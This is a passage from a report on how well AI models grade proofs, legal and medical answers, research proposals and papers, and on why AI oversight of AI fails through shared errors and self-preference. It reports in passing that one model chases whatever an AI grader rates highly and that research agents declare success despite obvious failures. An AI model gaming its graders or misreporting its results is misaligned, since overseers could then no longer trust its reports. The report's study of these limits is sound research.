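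Human graders also often disagree on the exact score when they use a four-point scale. In *IMProofBench*, they gave the same score 56% of the time and were within one point of each other 90% of the time. These figures don't show that o3 grades as well as humans, because the research-level problems in *IMProofBench* were much harder to grade than Olympiad problems.

Grayzel used the same 1,000 proofs but gave the judges a reference solution and asked only whether each proof passed, meaning it earned at least six marks out of seven. On the 200 proofs in the earlier worked example of Grayzel's proof grader, two cheap open models, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agreed with the experts 87.5% and 86% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%.

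Those differences are too small to show that the cheap judges were better, but Grayzel's analysis rules out that they were much worse. Claude cost about 16 cents per proof, a hundred times as much as GPT-OSS. The expensive models were still better at ranking proofs by quality, which matters to someone who needs more than a pass-or-fail grade.

Grayzel then ran three cheap judges on all 1,000 proofs and tried different ways of combining their verdicts.

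| Rule for passing a proof | Agreement with experts | Precision | Share of good proofs passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-120B passes it | 84.2% | 71.6% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash passes it | 87.3% | 81.5% | 81.2% |
| At least two of three judges pass it | 86.3% | 74.4% | 91.2% |
| All three judges pass it | 87.9% | 85.5% | 77.7% |

Even under the strictest rule, about one in seven of the proofs that passed was bad. If the three judges' mistakes had been unrelated, all three would have passed only about 3 of the 659 proofs that the experts failed, but they all passed about 45. Some bad proofs are harder to fault than others, and a few of the experts' marks may be wrong, but adding more judges of this kind helps much less than multiplying their error rates would suggest.

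### How much the reference solution does

A reference solution seems to make grading much easier, especially for weaker models. Naik and colleagues tested judges on Olympiad proofs without a reference solution, and the small open models were up to about 10 points behind the frontier models. In Grayzel's test, where judges had a reference solution, the best cheap judges matched the frontier models.

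The small models' mistakes fit this explanation. Without a reference, they accepted flawed proofs more often than the frontier models did, by an average of 13 points, but the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only about 1 point. A judge that can't solve a problem may not notice that a proof has skipped the hard part, and a reference solution shows where that part is.

This evidence is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models, instructions, proofs and pass marks. Luong and colleagues' results have a similar problem, because ProofAutoGrader had marking guidelines as well as a reference, and they scored it on averages. A controlled test would give the same judge the same proofs with and without the reference.

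The combination of prompts described earlier brought the small models close to the frontier without a reference. References may also make graders less reliable on unusual proofs. ProofAutoGrader was harsh towards such proofs, as we would expect if it looked for the reference solution's steps, although the paper doesn't establish the cause. A grader that worked this way would be least reliable on the most original work.

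### Legal research

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful recent test of an AI grader on professional work. Practising attorneys wrote 413 questions about US law, each with a reference answer and a rubric of about nine yes-or-no criteria. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion and its citations are genuine. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, answering 42.9% of the questions correctly.

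Before scoring with a model judge, the researchers had three attorneys and three models apply the rubrics to 45 answers, which gave 341 verdicts on individual criteria. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each agreed with the majority of the attorneys on 87.4% of the criteria, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on 86.5%. The attorneys agreed with one another on 83.4%.

These figures suggest that the models were about as reliable as an attorney, even though the models' scores are higher. Each model's verdicts were compared with the attorneys' majority verdict, which reduces the effect of one attorney's mistakes, while each attorney's verdicts were compared with another attorney's. If three people answer a yes-or-no question and any two of them agree 83.4% of the time, all three must agree about 75% of the time. The average attorney therefore matched the majority about 92% of the time. This overstates the attorneys'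 reliability relative to the models', because each attorney's own vote counted toward the majority.

The gap was even smaller on whole answers. GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys' majority on 39 of the 45 answers (86.7%), while attorneys agreed with each other 87.9% of the time. Mistakes on single criteria don't always change the overall result, because an answer that fails several criteria still fails if the judge misses one of those failures.

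Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 as their judge because it was about as likely to be too lenient as too strict, which keeps the average score accurate. But it was the wrong choice for someone who plans to rely on the answers that pass. Based on the published figures, GPT-5.4 marked as met about 17% of the criteria that the attorneys said an answer had failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for only about 9%, but it also rejected more of the criteria that the attorneys had passed.

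### Medical advice

HealthBench is OpenAI's benchmark of conversations about health. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each rubric item has a criterion, a positive or negative point value, and a record of whether the answer met the criterion. The original grader was GPT-4.1.

The usual measure of agreement here is macro-F1, which stops a grader from scoring well by always giving the commoner verdict. For the verdict "met", the calculation is:

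F1 = 2 × both / (2 × both + grader only + physician only)

"Both" is the number of criteria that the grader and the physician both marked as met, and the other two terms count the criteria that only one of them marked as met. Macro-F1 is the average of this F1 and the F1 for "not met." A grader that marks everything as met gets an F1 of zero for "not met," so its macro-F1 can't exceed 0.5.

OpenAI reported 0.709 for GPT-4.1. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the test on 3,000 of the answers and got 0.707. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on building medical language models, reports 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small open model. Physicians scored 0.672 when compared with other physicians who had graded the same answer.

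This comparison is fairer than the legal one because it compares both the model and the physicians with individual physicians. The small model agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed with each other. None of these scores is high, but since the physicians' own score is also low, much of the shortfall seems to come from unclear criteria or real differences of medical opinion.

Two graders with similar agreement can still give different scores. When the MeditronFO team graded OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with their own grader, the model scored 6.4 points lower than OpenAI had reported on one part of HealthBench. It scored higher on the other two parts, where even its score with little reasoning beat the one OpenAI had published for it with a lot of reasoning. The team concluded that no single correction could remove these differences, and that scores are comparable only when they come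 from the same grader.

Newer medical benchmarks also compare their graders with physicians. *LiveMedBench* (2026) has two physicians grade 50 cases and uses their agreement as the baseline. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares each of three senior physicians with the shared verdict of the other two, and a fourth settles disagreements. This keeps each physician's own judgement out of the verdict they are compared with.

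Its standard for accepting the model grader is less strict. The grader passes if its score is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if the margin of error around its score includes the physicians' average score. The second condition is easier to meet with a smaller sample, because the margin of error is wider.

### Reports, spreadsheets and presentations

Graders have more trouble judging whole pieces of work when no rubric breaks the work into parts. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a sales forecast or redesigning a factory layout. Experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which, and each comparison took them more than an hour on average.

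OpenAI also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make these comparisons. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. If one judgement was a win and the other a tie, that counted as half an agreement, so a grader that called everything a tie would have scored at least 50%.

The five-point difference in agreement probably understates how much less often the grader gives the majority's verdict than an expert does. If there were no ties and every expert had the same chance of giving the majority's verdict on every task, that chance would have to be about 82% for two experts to agree 70.8% of the time. A grader that agrees with a single expert 65.7% of the time would then give the majority's verdict only about 74% of the time. On the same assumptions, a grader that always gave the majority's verdict would agree with a single expert 82%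 of the time, so a grader can agree with experts more often than they agree with one another.

The grader was weakest on good work by OpenAI's own models, possibly because models tend to favour their own output. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because, for example, the grader couldn't use the internet, run programs in languages other than Python or interpret sounds other than speech well. They still recommended human experts for grading.

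The 65.7% is probably out of date, because GPT-5 is more than a year old and its successors do much better on JudgeBench-style tests. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes a later extension called GDPWorks, a set of 83 further tasks from the company Snorkel AI, each with its own grading rubric. The typical task takes an expert about four hours, compared with a little over two in GDPval.

### Who writes the rubrics

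In law and medicine, experts still write most of the rubrics that researchers trust, and their work is expensive. Each question in *Legal Research Bench* took about four hours of attorneys' time, and the attorneys used AI only for light copy-editing. Chen and colleagues spent about $154,000 on reference answers and rubrics for 872 legal questions, with three experts working on each.

The final set has 649 questions and 12,337 criteria. A model judge applied every criterion to answers from 18 models, producing more than 220,000 verdicts. On a sample that experts also graded, the judge agreed with them on 79% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.59. The experts did their work once per question, and the model then graded each new answer.

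AI has also started to help revise rubrics. Chen and colleagues had a large, a medium and a small model from the same family answer each question. If a smaller model outscored a larger one, or if good and bad answers got similar scores, they treated the rubric as possibly faulty. An AI agent then looked for vague or overly broad criteria and suggested repairs, which legal experts had to approve. This is a sensible way to find careless wording, but it assumes that the larger model gave the better answer, so it could wrongly flag a good criterion that catches a mistake only the larger model makes.

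In mathematics, a model has written grading instructions almost unaided. Naik and colleagues had Claude Code, a programming agent, write and revise prompts to help a small judge model find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. It produced 12 prompts, which the researchers compare to a rubric. One is an instruction to look for counterexamples to each lemma. The judge found the right error in 137 of the proofs with at least one of the prompts, and in 108 with the strictest prompt alone.

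Those prompts made the grader so strict that it also rejected many correct proofs. Claude Code therefore revised them for another 30 rounds to find the combination that worked best overall. Claude could write the instructions because it could test them against grades people had already given the proofs, and those grades determined which prompts were kept. Another model had used reference solutions to describe the errors.

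Writing a rubric for a new legal question is harder to automate this way. If the model writing the rubric misses an exception to a rule, the judge will pass answers that miss it too. To catch the omission, someone has to know about the exception or have good answers to compare with.

This also limits how far the results on graders apply outside benchmarks, exams and training, where many people or models answer the same question. A lawyer whose client has a new problem has neither a reference answer nor a rubric, and writing either would require doing most of the research. General criteria, such as whether the answer tells someone with chest pain to seek emergency care, can be reused across questions. But in *Does the Citation Matter?*, only 15% of the criteria were shared, and each of the others was written for a single conversation.

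## AI models as judges when there is no answer key

There is no reference answer or rubric for a scientist choosing the next project, a referee reading a new paper, or a manager deciding whether a competent report is also a good one. People who expect humans to keep the work of judging usually have judgements like these in mind. AI models are still poor at predicting which ideas experts will prefer. They do much better when researchers score their choices by how the ideas turned out, and in some tests they beat the experts.

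### Choosing between research proposals

Research on AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm, is a hard case for any judge. Much of it concerns systems that don't exist yet, so no quick experiment shows whether a project was worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can predict which of two safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers. They built the test in five steps:

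1. They collected 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have prompted them. Baig and colleagues discarded the poor questions, added some of their own and ended up with 45.
2. Claude wrote 135 new proposals, three for each question.
3. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience acted as raters. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and recorded whether their confidence was weak, medium or strong.
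4. The four raters split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and each rater then revised their own scores.
5. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals if one rater, after discussion, was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, with that rater's preference as the ground truth.

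Before any discussion, two raters, both experienced researchers, picked the same proposal 53% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not help, and agreement across all judgements was 49% afterwards. But when a rater was strongly confident after the discussion, raters from the other pair agreed 68% of the time. Only 65 of 353 comparisons met that standard, and on the rest the raters agreed no more often than chance.

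Requiring a two-point difference in scores raised agreement further, and Baig and colleagues estimate it at 77% for the finished set. Often no second rater had scored both proposals in a pair, so they simulated a second rater by drawing a score for each proposal from raters outside the original discussion. On the 50 pairs where another rater had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The others scored as low as about 41%, and none of them did clearly better than guessing. Fable 5 was the only model that reliably improved when it reasoned for longer, from 48% at low effort to 60% at the highest. The human estimate is based on 85 pairs, so it is nearly as uncertain as the model's score. The 17-point gap between the two is probably real, but it could be much smaller or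 larger.

The comparison favours the human raters in one respect, because they discussed the proposals and the models did not. But the raters spent only about six minutes reading each proposal and four discussing it.

Much of Fable 5's trouble came from the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. It scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about 4 of the 18 right, which is much worse than guessing. On those 18 pairs, models tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although their instructions told them not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. Human agreement was about 79% on a larger pool of different-question pairs, so the gap between Fable 5 and humans on such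 pairs is closer to 10 points.

The test may also be unusually hard for AI because Claude Opus 4.6 had already screened the proposals in several rounds, dropping those it rated lower. This removed most of the weaknesses that a model notices, so the differences left for the raters to judge were more likely to be ones that models miss. A model might do better at sorting unscreened ideas.

Newer models have not done better so far. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored near chance and one below it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest models at hard technical problems. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds it very intelligent but very unwise, with a habit of pursuing whatever an AI grader would rate highly. That is one user's opinion,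 but it fits a model that can solve problems without being able to tell which ones an expert would choose.

### Spotting a flawed plan

A research plan can address an important question and still be badly designed. For example, it might compare a new method with a weak rival, or measure something the hypothesis isn't about. Deciding whether the planned experiments could test the hypothesis is closer to verification than choosing a research direction is, so we might expect models to be better at it.

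AI models are not much better. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started with papers submitted to the ICLR conference between 2022 and 2026. It kept papers whose reviewers agreed closely about their soundness, and dropped those with middling scores. A model then extracted the plan from each paper, leaving out the results. This produced 1,099 proposals, of which the reviewers' scores marked 641 as sound and 458 as unsound.

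Twelve models judged the proposals twice, once with a normal prompt that asked for a structured assessment and once with a strict prompt that told them to assume a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong. The table shows results for five of the models and the average for all twelve.

| Model | Normal prompt: sound / unsound plans passed | Balanced accuracy | Strict prompt: sound / unsound plans passed | Balanced accuracy |
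|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 98.9% / 94.5% | 52.2% | 25.0% / 12.9% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.1% / 74.0% | 61.1% | 35.9% / 10.9% | 62.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.8% / 62.8% | 66.0% | 18.8% / 5.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% / 71.8% | 62.7% | 66.4% / 27.8% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.6% / 35.4% | 69.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Average of 12 | 91.8% / 74.0% | 58.9% | 36.2% / 19.9% | 58.2% |

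With the normal prompt, the average false positive rate was 74%. The strict prompt cut it to about 20%, but the models then also rejected nearly two-thirds of the sound plans. Most models rejected more plans without getting better at telling good ones from bad, so average balanced accuracy hardly changed. Opus 4.6 did improve, but GPT-5.4, which had scored best with the normal prompt, rejected every plan with the strict one.

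Whether the strict prompt is worth using depends on how many ideas someone has. Overall, 58% of these plans were sound, compared with about 63% of those that passed the normal check and about 72% of those that passed the strict one. A laboratory with far more ideas than it can test might accept losing most of the good ones for that improvement, but a doctoral student with four ideas probably would not.

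The reviewers who supplied the labels had read the whole paper, including the results, so they had information that the models didn't. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. The models' average false positive rate on these proposals barely changed, from 65.3% with the original labels to 64.8% with the new ones.

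Ho and colleagues caution that these judgements do not establish how well people can do this task, but counts derived from the published rates allow a rough comparison. If the conference reviewers' labels are the ground truth for both researchers and models, the 12 researchers passed 17 of 208 unsound plans (8%) and 69 of 119 sound ones (58%). Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the strict prompt, also passed 8% of the unsound plans but only 26% of the sound ones, less than half the researchers' rate. The researchers' balanced accuracy was 75%, against about 69% for the best model with either prompt.

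That is one of the few direct measurements of humans' advantage over AI in checking this kind of work. But the models are from early 2026 or before, and the researchers and conference reviewers belong to the same field, so their agreement may come partly from shared habits rather than seeing real flaws.

The models can detect gross errors. When Ho and colleagues took 100 sound plans and swapped in experiments that plainly did not fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The models have more trouble with subtle flaws. A system that looks up related papers still approved 66% of the unsound plans at a stricter cut-off. In the Qwen3.5 family, the model with 35 billion parameters rejected fewer unsound plans than the one with 2 billion.

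AI agents are similarly optimistic about their own research. Trehan and Chopra (2026) used six agents in four attempts to produce machine learning papers with little human help. Three attempts failed, and recurring faults included poor taste in designing experiments and declaring success despite obvious failures. The fourth produced a paper that a venue for AI-written research accepted after review by people and models.

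### Refereeing papers

The consistency of human referees is a useful baseline for judging whether AI can referee papers. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, programme chairs of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

They therefore agreed on 74% of the papers, but their kappa was only about 0.33, lower than the 0.40 for the graders in *IMProofBench*.

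An AI referee that disagrees with a human committee on a quarter of papers could therefore be no worse than a second human committee, or it could be much worse because it misses errors that both committees would catch. The rate of agreement alone isn't enough to tell which.

There is more evidence that AI can help people write reviews. In a randomised trial covering about 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, a model commented on reviewers' drafts, for example when a criticism was too vague for the author to act on. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews. Ho and colleagues cite this trial as evidence that AI can make reviews clearer and easier to act on. Reviewers still decided which papers to accept, so the trial did not test whether AI can make that decision.

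### When results decide who was right

AI does much better where an experiment can determine the answer. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) divides research taste into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and tests the last two. The model under test receives a research problem and designs a series of experiments. A second AI agent writes the code and reports the results. This agent is the same in every run, so that a model doesn't gain from being a good programmer. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

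Sherburn scores taste by how much computing it saves. If an expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a certain result and a model needs 10, the model has a multiplier of 2. The comparison used 24 human experts and eight unpublished tasks typical of work at leading AI laboratories. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best expert attempt counted.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 over those best attempts, at about one-thirtieth of the cost. With only eight tasks, the uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model may be barely ahead of the experts or far ahead.

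The multiplier for frontier models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have kept doubling only about every 15 months. One likely reason is that progress slows towards the end of a run. If an expert's last hours of computing add very little, a model with a slightly better score can match the expert's result many hours earlier. The three-month figure may therefore make the recent improvement look larger than it is.

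A similar contrast appears within AI safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents work on ten measurable faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (flattering users). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The models that struggled with *TASTE* are of the same generation as the models behind these agents, and come from some of the same developers.

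Part of the explanation is that an agent with a quick, reliable measurement doesn't need good judgement beforehand, because it can try an idea, look at the score and drop the idea if it fails. In *TASTE*, the choice has to come before anyone runs an experiment. As experiments get cheaper, people and models will rely on taste less often, at least in research where an experiment takes hours and gives a clear answer.

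Models can also learn to predict the results of experiments before they are run. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) took pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two methods of getting past a model's safety training, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and let it look up related papers. On ideas about language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, while human experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. On the full test set, it was right 77% of the time, while models without this training did no better than chance.

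This result is the best evidence that AI is capable of research judgement, and it also gives a reason for the poor scores on *TASTE*. GPT-4.1 was not a strong model even in 2025, but it beat the experts because the researchers could train it on thousands of choices with known results, as Wei's verifier's law would predict. Its accuracy fell to 63.6% on unpublished ideas, which suggests that some of its skill depended on what published work looks like.

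The human score in that study also matters, because experts who can't predict which of two methods will work better are a doubtful source of ground truth for tests like *TASTE*. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out an idea from either an expert or a model. Human reviewers had rated the AI ideas highly beforehand. Afterwards, ratings of the AI ideas fell much further than those of the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. The reviewers had misjudged the ideas, in this case in favour of AI.

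Not every later outcome is a good measure. *TastyBench*, a 2025 project by Parv Mahajan and colleagues, had models rank papers by how quickly they would gather citations. The models did badly, but in the project's summary Mahajan and colleagues say they suspect that citations are a flawed measure of a paper's worth. A paper on a fashionable subject, or one by a famous laboratory, will gather citations quickly whether or not its idea is good.

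### Good work and adequate work

Much professional work produces no number that shows whether it was good. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work and had people grade the results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

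GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level on one task, analysing a data centre.

Most of the models' faults on research tasks were in judgement. The models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so having them review and revise their drafts would not reliably have helped. Models can now supply the correct facts and sensible structure that an adequate report needs, but a good report also needs somebody to notice which finding matters most and reorganise the report around it.

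This is a small test by one employer. Epoch's staff know the organisation's preferences, and a new human employee who didn't would also fall short at first. Still, the graders were judging work that Epoch might have published, which makes this evidence more relevant to most office jobs than results on contest problems.

### Why agreement cannot show that a judge is better than experts

*TASTE*, like most tests of this kind, uses experts' preferences as the ground truth. Such a test can show that a model is worse than experts at predicting what other experts prefer, but it can't show that the model has better judgement than the experts.

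Suppose we somehow know which proposal is better in each of 100 pairs, and that the experts agree with each other on every pair but are wrong about 20. A perfect judge would agree with the experts on 80 pairs. A judge that had learned to copy the experts, including their mistakes, would agree on all 100, so it would score higher on agreement than the perfect judge.

When experts also disagree with one another, the labels contain noise, which limits the score of even a perfect copy. By the same arithmetic as for GDPval, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would score about 87% on *TASTE*. It would predict the field's opinion better than a typical rater, which is useful, but that opinion might still be wrong.

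Researchers have tried to avoid the problem by using only the cases where experts agree, but these tend to be easy. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, examined their own pilot test, in which three experts compared 250 pairs of items such as designs for books and brands. The experts agreed almost completely in those categories, and once the order of the items was random, so did all five models. Only purely visual comparisons showed any difference between the models.

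The same pilot shows how easily a test of taste can measure something else. In the pilot's first version, a program could have scored 95.6% by always picking the first item, or 91.2% by using a clue in the file names.

Looking only at cases where experts disagree causes a different distortion, which can make a model seem better than people when it isn't. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) studied three collections of software writing that several people had rated, including short messages that explain a change to a program. On nearly half of those messages, the six raters' scores differed by at least two points on a 0-to-4 scale.

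Earlier studies compared the models with the median of the human ratings but compared the humans only with one another. This favours the models, as it did in *Legal Research Bench*. He and colleagues instead compared each person's scores with the median of the other raters' scores. By this measure, the best model judges from the original studies agreed with the panel less well than a person did on all three collections. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on the older judges.

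This result is less favourable for AI than those from law and medicine, where the judges had rubrics. A rater needs far more judgement to decide whether a summary is "adequate" than to decide whether an answer mentions a particular rule.

On the most disputed items, a model could still seem to beat people. He and colleagues traced some of this to how the items had been selected. Suppose we select messages on which six people disagree. Some are truly ambiguous, but others are included because one rater misread them. This selection guarantees that the six will look inconsistent, so a seventh rater, whose mistakes played no part in it, will look better by comparison. To check this, He and colleagues put a person in the model's place, and that person gained the same apparent advantage on disputed summaries of code.

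When the aim is to predict what people like, a large panel solves most of these problems, because its average is what we want to know. In *TasteBench* (2026), untrained consumers rated food products, and the test was to predict which of two products the panel as a whole would score higher. The median person matched the rest of the panel on 65.0% of pairs, and the best model matched it on 66.1%. The model beat the typical taster partly because tasters hardly agree with one another. Across a wider set of pairs, it was about as good as a panel of two people, so a company would still learn more by asking twenty.

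For research, asking more people would only measure the field's opinion more precisely. Finding out whether a model's judgement is better than the experts' takes evidence from after the decision, and the raters' discussions in *TASTE* give some idea of how much that evidence could settle. Baig and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement as follows:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---:|
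| Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique will work | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One rater misread the proposal | 17% |
| One rater did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Confusing text | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal should answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Careful reading and a literature search could remove many of the mistakes in the lower rows, and AI is already good at both.

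Experiments could settle the differences in the first row. A funder could record the predictions of experts and models, carry out a sample of the proposals and see whose predictions came true. The sample would have to include some proposals that the experts rejected, because otherwise nobody would find out which good ideas the experts had missed, and a model that spotted them would get no credit. For peer review, the equivalent is to check later whether the results of both accepted and rejected papers could be repeated and whether readers found serious errors in them.

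This kind of evidence is slow and expensive to gather. Wen and colleagues could collect thousands of outcomes because machine learning papers report scores on shared benchmarks, but few fields have anything similar. Research into the risks of future AI systems may have no outcome to check until those systems exist.

No outcome would settle the second row. Two raters can agree about everything a project will find and still rank it differently, because one cares more about how important the question is and the other about whether anyone can finish the work in four months. Once a funder had decided which rater's priorities to use, a model could learn to apply them consistently.

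## What goes wrong when AI checks AI

An AI judge that catches 90% of faults in a test can catch far fewer in use, because the test has a fixed set of work, while in use the judge marks whatever a particular AI produces. That AI may make the same mistakes as the judge, write in a style the judge overrates, or have learned in training what the judge accepts.

### Faults that maker and checker both miss

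Suppose an AI writes a program with 1,000 faults and catches 900 of them. A second AI, which also misses 10% of faults, reviews the program. If the two models' misses are unrelated, the reviewer misses 10 of the remaining 100, so 1% of the original faults get through. But if faults that fool the first model also tend to fool the second, the reviewer might miss 60, and 6% would get through.

The reviewer's test score may not reveal this. The reviewer could still miss only 100 of the 1,000 faults overall, including those 60 and another 40 that the programmer noticed. It would then score 90% on a test containing all 1,000 faults. In use, only the 100 faults that the programmer missed are left to find, and the reviewer catches 40% of them.

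Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the overlap:

share both miss = m × c + r × √(m(1 − m) × c(1 − c))

Here m and c are the shares of faults that the maker and the checker miss, and r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated. In the example, m and c are both 0.1, so the first term is 1% and the second is r times 9%. For 6% of faults to get through, r has to be about 0.56.

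Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of open models to judge the same true and false statements. On average, both models accepted 13.3% of the false ones, and the correlation between their errors was about 0.25. In the example, a little over 3% of the faults would get through with that correlation. Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges what another wrote.

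### How alike models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 exam questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed on 42% of their joint errors, against 13% at random.

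This 60% measures something different from the figure in the worked example, which was the chance that the checker makes any error when the maker has made one. Random choice is also a low baseline, since a tempting wrong option attracts people as well as models. And if the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will count as sharing an error.

More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. This may be partly because the questions that good models still get wrong are more likely to be misleading or wrongly marked. But if the trend has continued, a better checker will miss fewer faults, and a larger share of those it misses will be ones the maker also missed.

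Later work has found similar results in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, marking the other models against its answers instead of the answer key. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers counted as wrong when the judge had answered incorrectly. A judge like this would be of little use for telling whether a new model has overtaken it.

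### Self-preference

An AI judge may favour its own output, or output like it. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models preferred their own output, and many researchers responded by using a different model as the judge. That removes the most obvious source of bias, but the new judge may still resemble the model it is judging and favour its output for that reason.

A high score for its own work doesn't prove that a judge is biased, because the work may really be better. Goel and colleagues separated the two explanations as follows:

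1. They gave 39 models thousands of difficult questions in multiple-choice form, which showed how accurate each model was.
2. They measured how similar each model's answers were to the judge's, beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance.
3. The models answered the same questions in their own words, and nine judges marked these answers without seeing the correct ones.
4. The researchers tested whether a judge gave higher marks to models more like itself after allowing for their accuracy.

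All nine AI judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After allowing for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

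Part of this "preference" is the shared error described above. A judge that makes the same mistake as the solver will accept the wrong answer whatever its style, so the result need not mean that judges favour the style of similar models. To isolate a judge's bias toward its own output, researchers would have to compare answers that experts consider equally good. Epoch AI's finding that models preferred their own drafts to better human work is more direct evidence of this bias, though it comes from one small test.

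The judges in Goel and colleagues' study date from 2024, and the largest effects were mostly in the small ones. More recent evidence suggests that the choice of judge matters less for ranking models. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), six judges from five developers marked answers to German law exams by 12 AI systems. The other five judges ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the main judge, GPT-5.4-mini (rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97). But this comparison would not reveal a bias that all six judges shared.

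### A judge tested on human work

*BenGER* also tested whether a model judge could replace an expert. For each of 15 legal cases, the researchers took one answer from a person, one from a person working with AI, and one from an AI alone, for 45 answers in total. The case's author graded each answer, and three other reviewers from a pool of five graded it blind.

Nagl and colleagues then compared the judge with each of the five reviewers to see which came closer to the case author's grades. The judge had to do at least as well as half of them to qualify as a replacement. GPT-5.4-mini matched or beat three of the five reviewers on human-written answers, but none on AI-written answers.

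This is weak evidence because there were only five reviewers, and Nagl and colleagues put the uncertainty range for the judge's pass rate at 15% to 95%. But the correlation between the judge's marks and the reviewers' average was also lower on AI-written answers (0.64) than on human-written ones (0.76).

Nagl and colleagues doubt that self-preference explains the result, partly because the judge agreed less with people on AI-written work. That is unconvincing, because a judge that overrated some models' answers would also agree less with people. Their better evidence is that all six judges did worse on AI-written answers, whichever company had made them. Disagreements were more common when an answer reached its conclusion in a different way from the reference solution.

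Whatever the cause, an employer who tests an AI judge on old human work, which is usually the work that already has grades, may learn little about how the judge will handle AI work. The test needs to include a sample of the work the judge will mark.

### What selection does to a judge

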